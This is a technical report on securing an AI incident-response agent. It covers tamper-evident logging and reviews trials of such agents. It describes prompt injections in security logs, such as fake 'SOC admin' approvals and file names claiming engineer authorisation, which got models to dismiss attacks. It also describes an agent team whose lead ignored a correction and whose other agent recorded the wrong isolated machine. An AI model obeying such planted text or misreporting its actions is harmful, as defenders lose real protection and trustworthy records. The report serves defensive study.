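| 1 | Session opened for FIN-22 | 5b1e | 5b1e |
| 2 | Block on 10.0.5.10 refused: protected target | a907 | 3cf2 |
| 3 | Block on 203.0.113.7 allowed, manifest 004417 | 61d4 | e85a |
| 4 | Firewall added rule 318 | f03c | 94b7 |

Suppose an intruder used planted text to steer the agent towards the monitoring server, and wants to hide this in order to do it again. The intruder changes the address in entry 2 to 198.51.100.44. A checker then hashes the altered entry together with the previous hash, 5b1e, and gets 3cf2, but the log still contains the original hash, a907. The checker therefore reports a break at entry 2.

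The intruder could replace a907 with 3cf2. Entry 2 would then pass, but the break would move to entry 3, because the checker would combine entry 3 with 3cf2 and get e85a instead of 61d4. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain. Kodathala's checker reports the first break it finds and whether the cause is a missing sequence number, a wrong link to the previous entry or a changed entry.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a hash-chained log of 10,000 entries by altering and deleting entries at ten positions. The checker caught nine of the ten alterations and nine of the ten deletions. It missed both changes to the last entry because their format stores an entry's hash only in the next entry, and no entry follows the last one. The test left the hashes in later entries unchanged, so it doesn't cover an intruder who also rewrites those hashes.

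### Storing the latest hash elsewhere

An intruder who controls the whole log can replace every hash from entry 2 onwards with those in the table's last column. The new chain is valid because computing a hash requires no secret. The log service's signature does not help if the intruder controls the service, because the intruder can sign the new entries with its key.

The remedy is to anchor the log, which means giving its latest hash to someone the intruder cannot control. Suppose that at 14:05 the log service sends "four entries, latest hash f03c" to a server run by the company's auditors. The server adds the time and signs the message with its own key. If the intruder rewrites the log at 14:30, the fourth hash becomes 94b7 and no longer matches the auditors' copy.

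Anchoring also reveals when entries have been deleted from the end of a log. If the intruder deleted entries 3 and 4, the first two would still form a valid chain with no sign of the deletion, but the auditors' copy would show that the log had been longer.

The outside party has to be independent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log in the operator's own trust domain still requires everyone else to trust the operator. An outside timestamping service or a public log can be more independent. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. They estimated that anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They consider a blockchain worthwhile when organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance on someone to trust. For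 a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain and write-once storage sufficient.

Entries written since the last anchor remain exposed to undetected tampering. With batches of 100 entries and one event a second, they can be exposed for up to 100 seconds. A response agent might write only a few entries per incident and take days to fill a batch, so the SOC should anchor the log every minute or so and whenever a session closes. Someone also has to notice when an anchor is missing, because an intruder could stop sending them.

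### Proving that one entry belongs to the log

An outside auditor may need to check a single entry, such as the refused block on 10.0.5.10. With a hash chain, the auditor has to follow every link from that entry to the latest anchored hash. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, that means about 524,000 links on average, or nearly 17 megabytes of hashes.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. If a, b, c and d are the hashes of the four FIN-22 entries, the tree has the root

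R = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d)).

To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the log service supplies the entry, the hash d and the combined hash H(a ‖ b). The auditor computes c from the entry, combines it with d, combines that hash with H(a ‖ b), and compares the result with the anchored root. Two hashes are enough for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long.

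*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) adapted the Merkle tree to logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, the prototype produced a complete proof of about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. It could record 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than a response agent is likely to produce.

Their design also lets an auditor compare two versions of a log. An auditor who kept Monday's root can ask on Friday for a short proof that Friday's log still contains all of Monday's entries in the same order. This exposes a log service that returns to an earlier point in the log and continues with different entries. Auditors also need to exchange the roots they receive, or get them from one public place, because a dishonest log service could show each auditor a different log.

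The tree can also carry labels, and each hash then covers the labels beneath it as well. If the SOC labels every refusal, an auditor can request all the refusals and receive proof that the log service omitted none of the labelled entries.

These proofs help only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach explain that if the people running a log service know nobody will check a particular root, they can change the entries under it without being caught. Checks can be random, because they are still very likely to detect repeated tampering.

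Certificate Transparency uses Merkle trees at a much larger scale. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website, so a certificate issued to the wrong party can let an impostor pass as a bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of these certificates that anyone can audit. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same design to agents' actions. A SOC would probably not want to publish its actions, but it could publish the tree roots, which do not contain the log entries.

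### Erasing old logging keys

Sometimes a machine has to keep its own log until it can send the entries elsewhere. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to protect entries written before a break-in. The machine shares a starting key, k(1), with a trusted server. For each entry it computes a keyed hash of the chain so far, then replaces the key:

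t(i) = HMAC(k(i), h(i)), and k(i+1) = H(k(i)).

The logger stores t(i) with the entry and permanently erases the key k(i). An intruder who breaks in after the fourth FIN-22 entry finds only k(5). To rewrite entry 2, the intruder would need k(2), k(3) and k(4), but there is no practical way to reverse the hash function and recover them from k(5). The server still has k(1), so it can compute every key and check every entry.

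The intruder can delete entries but cannot forge replacements. A properly closed log ends with a special entry that carries its own keyed hash, so an intruder who cuts the log short cannot add a valid ending at the new position. The server detects the loss when it next receives the log. Each entry is protected only once the machine erases its key, so an intruder who arrives just before k(4) is erased can still rewrite entry 4.

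Schneier and Kelsey say the technique is unnecessary when a machine has a fast, reliable and secure connection to a trusted server, because the machine can send each log entry to the server as it writes it. In the FIN-22 design, the gateway would normally have such a connection to the log service. Erasing keys would be more useful for the endpoint program on FIN-22, because that machine may already be under attack, and for a gateway that has to store entries during a network failure.

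### False entries and missing entries

All of these methods protect an entry once the log service accepts it, but the entry may have been false when it was written. If malware on FIN-22 writes a false entry, the current key will authenticate it.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a coding agent whose software kept a hash-chained record. They made the software leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

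Records can also lose information without an attack. When a model sent several tool calls at once, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked complete. This or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs with one model.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal small changes to records. Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 records and asked three language models to identify the altered ones. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

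Zhao argues that better cryptography would not help with omissions, using two possible versions of the FIN-22 incident. In one, the agent makes a single block. In the other, it also blocks the payroll provider and leaves that action out of its log. The two logs are identical, so no check that reads only the log can establish that the second block never happened. Signatures and outside anchors don't change this, because they cover only the entries that the agent's software submits.

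A flawless log cannot by itself prove that a rule was always followed, though one bad entry can disprove it. Suppose the SOC claims that every block in November had a signed manifest. If the record of manifests is complete, a single confirmed block without a manifest would refute the claim. To support the claim, the SOC would need independent evidence that the log includes every block.

### Comparing the gateway's log with the firewall's

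The agent's software should therefore not write the main record of its own actions. The enforcement gateway is a better choice because every authorised change must pass through it and planted text cannot rewrite its code. The gateway can also record what it sent to the firewall, rather than only what the agent requested.

But the gateway can fail or come under attack, and it has no record of changes that bypass it. The firewall keeps its own record of rule changes, so the SOC can check each record against the other. The invented results below show what the SOC might find.

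| Gateway's log | Firewall's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Block on 203.0.113.7 | The same block | The records agree |
| No entry | Block on 10.0.5.10 at 14:09 | Someone bypassed the gateway, an administrator made the change by hand, or the gateway lost its entry |
| Block on 198.51.100.30, marked as completed | No such rule | The firewall lost its entry, or the gateway's entry is false |

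Dai and colleagues tested a similar comparison. They recorded an agent's messages to the model and its actions on the test environment from outside the agent's software, then compared this record with the software's own. The comparison used rules fixed in advance, and it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The agents were writing code rather than responding to incidents, but the method does not depend on the task.

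A mismatch between two logs does not always show who was responsible. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, an agent's signed log contains three emails and the mail gateway's log contains four. Several people and programs could have used the account that sent the fourth email, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it. The enforcement gateway should therefore have a firewall account that no other person or program uses, and each firewall rule should include its manifest's serial number where the product allows. That account should not be able to delete the firewall's log. Otherwise, an intruder who took over the gateway could erase that independent record too.

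If both logs lose entries, the SOC may still be able to estimate how many actions neither recorded. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate animal populations from the overlap between two samples. Suppose one log contains 50 actions, another contains 40, and 20 appear in both. The second log contains 20 of the first log's 50 actions, or 40%. If it contains the same share of all actions, there were about 100 in total. The two logs together contain 70, so about 30 are missing from both.

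This simple version assumes that each log loses entries independently, which would be false if an attacker suppressed the same action in both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tested the approach on a system that lost records without an attacker's involvement. With two activity logs alone, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in only 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised that to 269 runs. For the SOC, the equivalent would be a list of the firewall rules now in force, though this would still miss a block that someone had added and then removed.

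### Write-once storage and the cost of recording

Hashes make deletion detectable but cannot prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey say prevention requires a medium that nobody can rewrite, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cloud providers now sell similar storage, which rejects changes and deletions until a set date. A Merkle tree suits this storage because the tree's completed parts never change.

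*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* proposes storing logs in write-once cloud storage for real deployments, but its prototype only appended entries to ordinary local files. In isolation, saving an entry to disk took a median of 4.1 milliseconds, and 1% of writes took more than 11.6 milliseconds. The median rose to 16.5 milliseconds when the whole system was running, although checks by a language model made up most of the total delay of about 980 milliseconds. The write times are for local files, not the proposed cloud storage. The paper also found that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, kept its logs in an ordinary folder where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete them.

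The cryptography itself adds very little time. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, recording an event with a hash chain, Merkle tree and anchoring took a median of 48 millionths of a second, against 20 for plain logging. Preparing an anchor took much longer, about 30 thousandths of a second, but was needed only once every 100 events and could run in the background.

Holding log entries in memory before saving them is faster than writing each one to disk, but a crash can lose them. According to *No Decision Without a Record*, the policy engine OPA holds its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest entries when space runs out. Another system returns its decision first and writes the record afterwards. An attacker could exploit either arrangement by flooding the system with requests or crashing it before it saves the entries.

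The gateway can avoid this by saving an entry before it acts and another when it has the result. If the second entry is missing, the SOC knows to check the firewall. The stricter rule is to refuse any action that the gateway cannot record, but then an attacker who disables the log service also stops the agent from containing malware. A local log with erased keys would let the gateway continue for a while. Once that log is full, the gateway should refuse further requests from the agent, and analysts should take over.

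### What the SOC can do with the log

The log helps the SOC attribute an action, reverse it and revoke the access behind it. It does not directly prevent misuse. Recording a block on the payroll provider has no effect on the block, and if the gateway does not carry out an action without a record, the gateway prevents the action, not the log.

Attribution means working out who or what caused an action. The entry for the payroll block would identify the agent, the manifest, the policy version and the evidence the agent had retrieved. An analyst could then find the planted record on FIN-22 and see that the policy service had followed its rules. The log would not identify the person behind the malware, and an approval would show only that someone used a particular account.

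Separate fields also make the search faster. Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check in an invented incident. A text search of a plain log returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned just that one. They designed both the incident and the query, so the difference may be smaller in real investigations.

The analyst can also search the same evidence field for the planted record's hash to find every other session in which an agent retrieved it. If any of those sessions are still open, the SOC can use the token identifiers in their log entries to revoke the agent's access before it acts on the false evidence again. The SOC can also add the payroll provider to the protected list and raise the minimum policy version to invalidate older manifests.

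To undo a block, the analyst needs the result field, which gives the number of the firewall rule to remove. The log should also record the earlier state of anything the agent changed. Otherwise, the SOC might re-enable an account that was already disabled and should stay that way. Some actions cannot be undone this way. A hash can identify a deleted file but cannot restore it, and removing the block on the payroll provider does not send the payments that failed while it was in place.

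## What have trials of constrained response agents found?

Some trials of these controls measure whether a filter recognises hostile text, others whether an agent stops an attack, and a few how much damage an agent does to a working network. None of these trials tested a response agent with session tokens, signed manifests and a tamper-evident log together, so they provide only partial evidence about the full FIN-22 design.

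### Screening hostile log text

Koutidis and colleagues tested the two halves of their system separately. They first tested the proxy that screens text going to and from the model. They collected 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 ordinary log lines and had a 14-billion-parameter model classify them, first alone and then behind the proxy. They also tried two ways of reducing the delay.

| Configuration | Hostile inputs caught | False alarms | Model calls per request | Median time |
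|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1 | 0.31 s |
| Full proxy | 94.5% | 0.1% | 3.00 | 14.14 s |
| Pattern filter, then full proxy | 95.0% | 0.1% | 2.88 | 14.11 s |
| Small model first, proxy only for suspicious inputs | 58.0% | 0.0% | 1.15 | 0.18 s |

The full proxy missed 11 of the 200 hostile inputs. The false alarm rate is based on a single log line, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%. A SOC that screened 10,000 harmless requests a day could then wrongly refuse nearly 60 of them, rather than the 10 expected at the measured rate.

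The delay arises because a harmless request needs three model calls in sequence: to check the input, do the work and check the reply. At 14.14 seconds per request, a machine handling one request at a time would finish about 6,100 a day. Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, put a typical SOC's load at 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day. Grouping alerts into incidents would reduce the load, and faster hardware would shorten the delay. Koutidis and colleagues consider the delay acceptable where a person reviews the action anyway, but too long for tasks such as checking a login.

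Neither shortcut solved this. The pattern filter, which uses no model, caught all 50 disguised inputs, but the researchers had written it to reverse the same four disguises they used to make those inputs, such as Base64 encoding and lookalike letters. The small model was fast because it passed most requests straight through, including 42% of the hostile ones. When the researchers had the proxy recheck everything the small model classified as harmless, detection returned to 95.0%, but the average rose to 3.64 calls per request, more than the proxy needed by itself.

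The rise from 25.0% to 94.5% is weaker evidence for a SOC than it looks, because all the hostile inputs came from three general jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether a model will comply with harmful requests. The team wrapped 150 of these prompts in web requests, system logs and login banners, and the other 50 inputs were disguised versions. A request for harmful content looks out of place in a login record, unlike a planted entry on FIN-22 saying that 203.0.113.7 is an approved backup service.

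The comparison also started from a low baseline, since the model alone scored 25.0%. It made one quick classification and tended to output "no" unless an input obviously looked like an injection. It was not working as a response agent, so the score does not mean that the other 75% of the inputs would have changed its actions.

### Attacks written for a SOC

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested prompt injections written for security logs. They placed the injections in synthetic records of attacks such as database intrusions and password guessing, then asked GPT-4o mini to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. Each test condition included 120 malicious records.

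Plain orders to ignore previous instructions never got the model to classify an attack as benign, but false claims of authority, such as a note from a "SOC admin" that the entry was approved, did so for 68% of the malicious records. Warning the model that log fields were untrusted data cut this to 15%. With both the warning and a fixed set of allowed answers, the rate was 33%.

The fixed answers resemble a closed action list. In the response task, the model had to pick one of three prepared recommendations, and false claims of authority still led it to recommend no action on 20% of the attacks. A closed list limits what an agent can do, but it has to allow the agent to do nothing, which is often what the attacker wants.

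These results come from one old model and invented logs. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models in a simulated company network. An attacking model wrote text into fields an intruder could control, saw whether the defending model closed the alert, and tried again. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it got 22% of the targeted cases closed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it got 17% closed on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate.

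The successful text contained no instructions. One program's file name included a ticket number and a statement that the site reliability engineering team had authorised a debugging session. Fixed strings telling the model to classify the activity as benign had almost no effect. A proxy that looks for instructions in log text may therefore do well on jailbreak tests but miss the attacks most likely to work on a response agent.

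### The live test with 54 alerts

In the second test, Koutidis and colleagues staged three attacks against a running copy of their SIEM system. The agent received 54 alerts and proposed 41 actions.

The first attack, repeated guesses at a login password, produced 26 alerts and 36 proposed address blocks. All 36 named the right target, including one from an alert that contained an injection. The other two attacks produced 14 alerts each. They led to one proposal to kill a process, which named the wrong target, and four to block an address instead of disabling the account the intruder was using.

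Of the 41 proposals, 36 (88%) were correct, all of them in the easiest scenario, where the attacker's address appeared in the log and blocking it was the obvious response. All 36 targeted the same staged attacker, so they are closer to one repeated decision than to 36 separate successes. In the other two scenarios, 28 alerts led to five proposals, none of which had both the expected action and the right target.

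The system ran in manual mode and dispatched nothing, so the researchers' claim that their controls contained the mistakes is partly inference. They argue that the manager would have rejected the process target because it was in the wrong format. That is plausible for this mistake, but the number of another running process would have passed the format check. They also count the four address blocks as contained because the action was on the closed list, but the list would therefore have allowed those blocks while the intruder kept a working account.

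The agent took 19 to 58 seconds to turn an alert into a proposal. All the alerts in the live test came from attacks, so the test did not measure how often the agent would propose blocking an innocent address.

### Blocking an attack in a testbed

PocketAgents, which keeps each agent's limits in a manifest, went further by carrying out its blocks. Barbieri and colleagues tested it in Perry, a testbed that emulates a small company network. An automated attacker modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group scanned the network, spread between machines, contacted its operator and copied files out. Each trial used either the operator-contact agent or the stolen-data agent.

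The researchers planned 36 runs, three for each combination of six models and two agents. Half never reached the agent because the model providers rejected the requests. Two of the model names no longer worked, and a third model did not accept the temperature setting, which controls how much its output varies. The other 18 runs gave these results:

| Model | Operator-contact agent | Stolen-data agent | Attacks contained |
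|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3 blocks | 3 blocks | 6 of 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3 blocks | 2 blocks, 1 malformed report | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 blocks, 1 decision not to act | 3 malformed reports | 2 of 6 |

In the 13 runs with a valid block, the attack stayed on one machine and no files left the network. In the other five, it infected seven machines and took four files. The blocks came 26 to 76 seconds after the first prompt, not counting the time the testbed needed to notice the attack and start the agent.

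GPT-4o mini's malformed reports contained an analysis in ordinary prose but not the required fields. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during one investigation, then left the report out of its final answer. The software accepts a report only in the final answer because the agent's conclusions may have changed since an earlier report.

These failures make it hard to tell whether the manifest improved security. No agent requested a forbidden action, and every block named the attacker's address and port, so the checks had no harmful block to stop. Their only visible effect was to reject four reports in runs where the attack then succeeded. Strict rejection may still be worthwhile, since guessing a target from loose prose could cut off the wrong machine. Showing this would require running the same models without the report format, which Barbieri and colleagues did not do.

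A grounding check tests whether the target of a requested action appears in the evidence the agent retrieved. The researchers applied this check only after the runs, using the recorded search results. It would stop an agent from blocking an address it had made up, but it would not protect the monitoring server in the FIN-22 incident, because that server's address, 10.0.5.10, appears in the logs.

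Every run also contained a real attack alongside harmless background connections, so an agent that blocked something every time it ran might have scored well. The researchers used one attack scenario and say that three runs per combination cannot support confidence intervals. Even if the 13 blocks had been independent decisions, an agent that chose the wrong target up to a fifth of the time could have got all 13 right by luck.

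All three models were old by late 2026, and two were already old when GPT-5.2 came out. Newer models would probably write fewer malformed reports, because filling in fixed fields is fairly simple. It is less clear whether they would choose targets better on a busy network.

### A response guard for vehicles

Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues (2026), in *CyberLLM*, describe a more elaborate set of controls for cars, where a wrong response could affect safety. Their system looks for security flaws in source code, logs and the connections between a vehicle's components. It applies fixed rules first, then uses a language model to explain the findings and add others. A decision agent chooses one of four levels of response, from none to hard.

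Before each step of the response runs, a guard checks four conditions:

- The task is one the system may perform.
- The action serves that task.
- The information behind the action came from an authenticated source.
- The action writes only to trusted destinations.

A separate language model also checks whether the action serves its stated purpose. This model can block an action that the fixed rules would allow, but it cannot approve one they forbid. The system records past incidents with a keyed hash, so an intruder without the key cannot insert a false precedent.

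The trial tested only how well the system finds flaws in code. The researchers wrote nine vehicle software modules containing 47 known vulnerabilities, plus two clean files. The fixed rules alone found 16 of the 47, or 34%. With GPT-4o added, the system found about 33, or 70%. Neither version reported a flaw in the clean files.

The paper reports this as perfect precision, but the figure is based on only two files. Its evaluation did not count unexpected findings in the nine vulnerable modules as errors, because the list of known flaws might be incomplete. It also counted any finding within three lines of a known flaw as correct, even if the finding named the wrong kind of flaw.

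These results don't test the guard. Petrovic and colleagues conclude that the system never carries out an unsafe action without approval, but they report no trial in which an attacker tried to make it do so. The system's way of handling refusals particularly needs such a trial, because when the guard refuses a plan, the system tries again with a stronger level of response. An attacker who could provoke refusals might therefore push the system towards more disruptive actions, although the guard would check those too.

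### Measuring signatures and policy checks

*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a trial of signed credentials, though it did not involve security response. It passed 2,000 synthetic requests from AI agents through six versions of a gateway, each with a different set of checks. Of these requests, 1,093 were attacks, 555 were legitimate actions that the gateway should allow, and the rest were harmless in intent but broke an access rule.

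| Checks in place | Attacks stopped | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Access by role | 67.4% | 0% |
| Also keeps organisations' data separate | 72.3% | 0% |
| Also applies a policy and a risk score | 74.6% | 4.7% |
| Also verifies signed credentials | 75.3% | 4.7% |

The signature check stopped eight more attacks. Six used a credential signed with the attacker's own key, and two used a valid credential copied from another request. Across ten sets of synthetic requests, the average gain was 0.8 percentage points.

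That figure is a poor estimate of how useful signatures are. Only 101 of the 1,093 attacks involved a compromised credential, and the other checks had already stopped 93 of those. The signature check stopped all eight that were left, so it could not have stopped more in that set. It would have looked more useful if the set had included more credential attacks.

The credentials were also weaker than the FIN-22 token. They did not name an operation or target, and they never expired. The gateway kept no record of used credentials, so an attacker could have sent an identical request twice. The fullest version of the gateway signed a record of every decision, which raised the median decision time to about 0.1 milliseconds. Ali and colleagues did not test whether anyone could alter or remove a record unnoticed.

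A second test replayed attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against AI agents. The gateway allowed an agent to send something only to a destination that the user had named or that appeared in the organisation's directory. It stopped 523 of 588 harmful goals and left 91 of 97 ordinary tasks unaffected. The rule would be hard to use for incident response, because the user won't have named a new attacker's address and the directory won't list it. The replay also assumed that the agent obeyed every injection, so it did not test how a live model would react to a refusal.

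There is even less evidence for signed logs for response agents. *SENTINEL-RL* describes a cryptographically signed ledger and a simulated copy of the network for trying out actions before they run, but Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested neither. On recorded network data, their system found 87% of the attacks, and 91% of the events it flagged were real attacks. It took a median of 6.3 seconds to produce a recommendation, not counting the time for a person to decide or for the action to run.

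### Acting against the wrong target

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured how often agents take unnecessary action during a simulated attack. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine and tries to take data. Meanwhile, the agent can search logs, isolate machines, block domains and reset users. Some of the evidence contains injections.

Barnes ran four models through 40 incidents each. The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they often acted against something harmless as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 45% of incidents and GPT-5.2 in 82.5%. Each model looked up trusted evidence about its target before at most 55% of its actions. Obvious injections affected at most 7% of any model's incidents, while injections written to fit the incident affected 15% to 25%.

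GPT-5.2 looks reckless in *OpenSec*, but in PocketAgents it contained all six attacks with the right target. The manifest may explain some of the difference. PocketAgents allowed one kind of action and required the agent to confirm an attack first, while *OpenSec* offered several actions and more chances to make a mistake. But the attacks, evidence and scoring also differed, so we can't tell from these results how much the manifest helped.

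Later work suggests that choosing the response remains difficult. *SecRespond* (2026) tested 23 leading models on disk copies and security alerts from ten compromised machines. No model found and fixed every problem on any machine. The models handled problems flagged by alerts well, but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert.

A team of agents can act on the wrong target even when one of them has found the right one. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which one agent traced an intrusion to the server vpn-gw-2, but the lead agent had already isolated vpn-gw-1 and refused to change the target. The first agent objected, yet still listed vpn-gw-1 as the isolated machine in its final record. Signing the lead agent's order would not have caught the error, because the signature would have been valid.

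### The cost to a working network

A trial can show whether a response does more good than harm only if it includes ordinary users who can lose access. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that included such users. It ran on a cyber range, a network of 37 virtual machines built for attack exercises. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, using rewards in a simulator, and did not contain a language model. Their closed action list allowed them only to power off a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network.

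The researchers gave each machine a value for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At each step, the cost was

cost = Σ(C + I) over compromised machines + ΣA over machines powered off,

plus half of A for any machine that the agent had only cut off. They ran 134 two-hour episodes against two automated attackers. The focused one took a fairly direct route to the payroll server, and the exploratory one chose its targets more randomly. The table shows average total costs with simulated users on the network, where lower is better.

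| Defender | Focused attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule that responds to every recognised alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Best trained agent | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing had a lower total cost against the focused attacker than either automated defence. Both defences reduced the damage from the attack, but they disabled so many machines that the total cost went up. Without simulated users, the fixed rule's cost against that attacker fell from 9,525 to 4,721, mainly because there were fewer false alarms to respond to, so a trial that left out ordinary activity would have overstated how well the rule performed.

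These totals depend on the values the organisation assigns, and this scenario weighted availability heavily. There were only five human defenders, so their lead is uncertain too. Even so, the trial shows that an agent limited to a closed list of valid commands can do more harm than the intruder if it uses them too freely.

Canale's simulation showed a different trade-off, between speed and coverage. When a person reviewed every alert, the defenders contained 32 of 73 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. When the system automatically isolated machines or accounts after a confident verdict from the model, the median fell to 8.9 minutes, but the system contained only 17 attacks. The model had classified some real attacks as benign. The system took 16 actions a day, two of them against harmless activity.

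Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts before the model could judge them. Across three simulated networks, 80% of the detected attacks reached an analyst regardless of what the model concluded, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it was left to judge. On three new networks, it dismissed four attacks. These are among the better results for placing fixed rules around a model, but they concern which alerts people see, not which actions an agent takes.

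### What each trial measured

The results are hard to combine because the trials measured different things. An agent that scores well at recognising hostile text may still choose the wrong action, and one that contains an attack may harm others in doing so.

| Trial | Recognising or resisting hostile text | Choosing the action and target | Containing the attack | Harm to normal operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
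| Koutidis and colleagues | Mostly general jailbreaks | 54 staged alerts | No actions carried out | False alarms on log lines only |
| Barbieri and colleagues | Not tested | 18 runs | Yes, in a testbed | Not tested |
| Petrovic and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ali and colleagues | Synthetic and replayed attacks | No live agent | Not tested | Legitimate requests refused |
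| Barnes | Injections in the evidence | Four models, 40 incidents each | In simulation | Wrong actions counted, not their cost |
| Canale | Attacker that adapts | Wrong actions counted | In simulation | Wrong actions counted, not their cost |
| Nyberg and colleagues | Not tested | Only through total cost | Yes, in a cyber range | Yes, with simulated users |

Barnes and Canale ran the broadest trial with language models, but did not test session tokens or signed manifests. Nyberg and colleagues had the best measure of harm, but their agents did not read log text and so could not be misled by false information in it. The SafeHarness trial compared an agent with and without protection, but it used general tasks and did not test the tokens alone.

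### The missing experiment

The missing trial would run the same response agent on the same incidents, with and without each control. The incidents would include both attacks and harmless events that look like attacks, such as a nightly backup or an engineer working late. Ordinary users would be active throughout. With five controls, the researchers would need at least seven versions of the system: one with all five, one with none, and five that each lack a different control.

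Each control also needs an attack that it could plausibly stop. Otherwise it will appear useless, as CapSeal's limits on credential use did when none of the agents tried to misuse their credentials. For the FIN-22 design, the trial could include these attacks:

| Control removed | Attack to include | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Closed action list | Planted text that asks for a shell command | Unlisted commands that run |
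| List of protected targets | A log entry that blames 10.0.5.10 | Minutes without monitoring |
| Session tokens, replaced by a standing key | A thief who copies the credential during the incident | Actions the thief completes |
| Signed action manifests | A program that changes the target after the policy decision | Altered requests carried out |
| Tamper-evident log | An intruder who edits the log before an analyst reads it | Changes found, and time taken to undo the damage |

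The researchers should report the results for each attack separately. A single average would mostly reflect how many attacks of each kind they had chosen, as it did for the signatures that Ali and colleagues tested. For every version, they should also record the attacks contained, how long containment took, the legitimate actions refused and the disruption to users. They should compare these results with those of human defenders, a scripted playbook and a defender that does nothing.

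A trial should let the attacker see the result of each attempt and try again, because fixed injections greatly understate the risk. It should also use live, current models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that plain override instructions would succeed 92% of the time in the classification task, but these instructions never succeeded against the real model.

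Barbieri and colleagues plan some of this for their next study, including harmless traffic, a version without the report format, and a grounding check before each action. Their current trials are too small to detect most differences. If a control cut the share of harmless incidents with a wrongful block from 4% to 2%, researchers would need about 1,140 harmless incidents for each version, or nearly 8,000 for all seven, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level.

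PocketAgents runs took 4 to 16 minutes on average, depending on the model and agent. At ten minutes each, 8,000 runs would take about eight weeks on one testbed, or under three days on 20 copies. The attack runs would add to this, but replaying identical incidents in every version would reduce the number of runs needed. The experiment would be expensive for a small research group, but a company that sells response agents could easily afford it.

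## Which actions should need a person's approval?

A person who checks each action can stop the agent from disconnecting the wrong machine, but the attack can spread while the agent waits for an answer. In Canale's simulation, automatic containment took about a third as long as review by a person, though it contained fewer attacks. A SOC therefore has to decide which actions need approval despite the delay.

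A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, H the harm a wrong action would do, and c the chance that the approver would catch it. Let d be the delay in minutes, and s the harm that a real attack does in each of those minutes. Approval is worthwhile when

p × c × H > (1 − p) × d × s.

Suppose one proposal in ten is wrong, and the approver takes ten minutes to answer and catches 80% of the wrong ones. If a real attack does one unit of harm a minute, waiting for approval adds 0.9 × 10 × 1 = 9 units of harm on average. If mistakenly blocking an outside address might do 20 units of harm, approval would prevent only 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 units on average, so the agent should act at once. If mistakenly isolating a shared server would do 1,000 units of harm, approval would prevent 80 units on average, far more than the delay adds, so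 the agent should wait.

A SOC will rarely know these numbers, and an attacker who plants log entries can raise p. But the formula shows that an action needs approval less when it is easy to undo, because H is smaller, and that waiting for approval is pointless if the approver agrees to everything, because c is then zero.

### Speed and caution

*Agentic security*, an article from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argues that organisations have to automate their response when threats move at machine speed. The article is mainly about stopping AI agents that misbehave, and it recommends containing some behaviour immediately and leaving the rest to human judgement.

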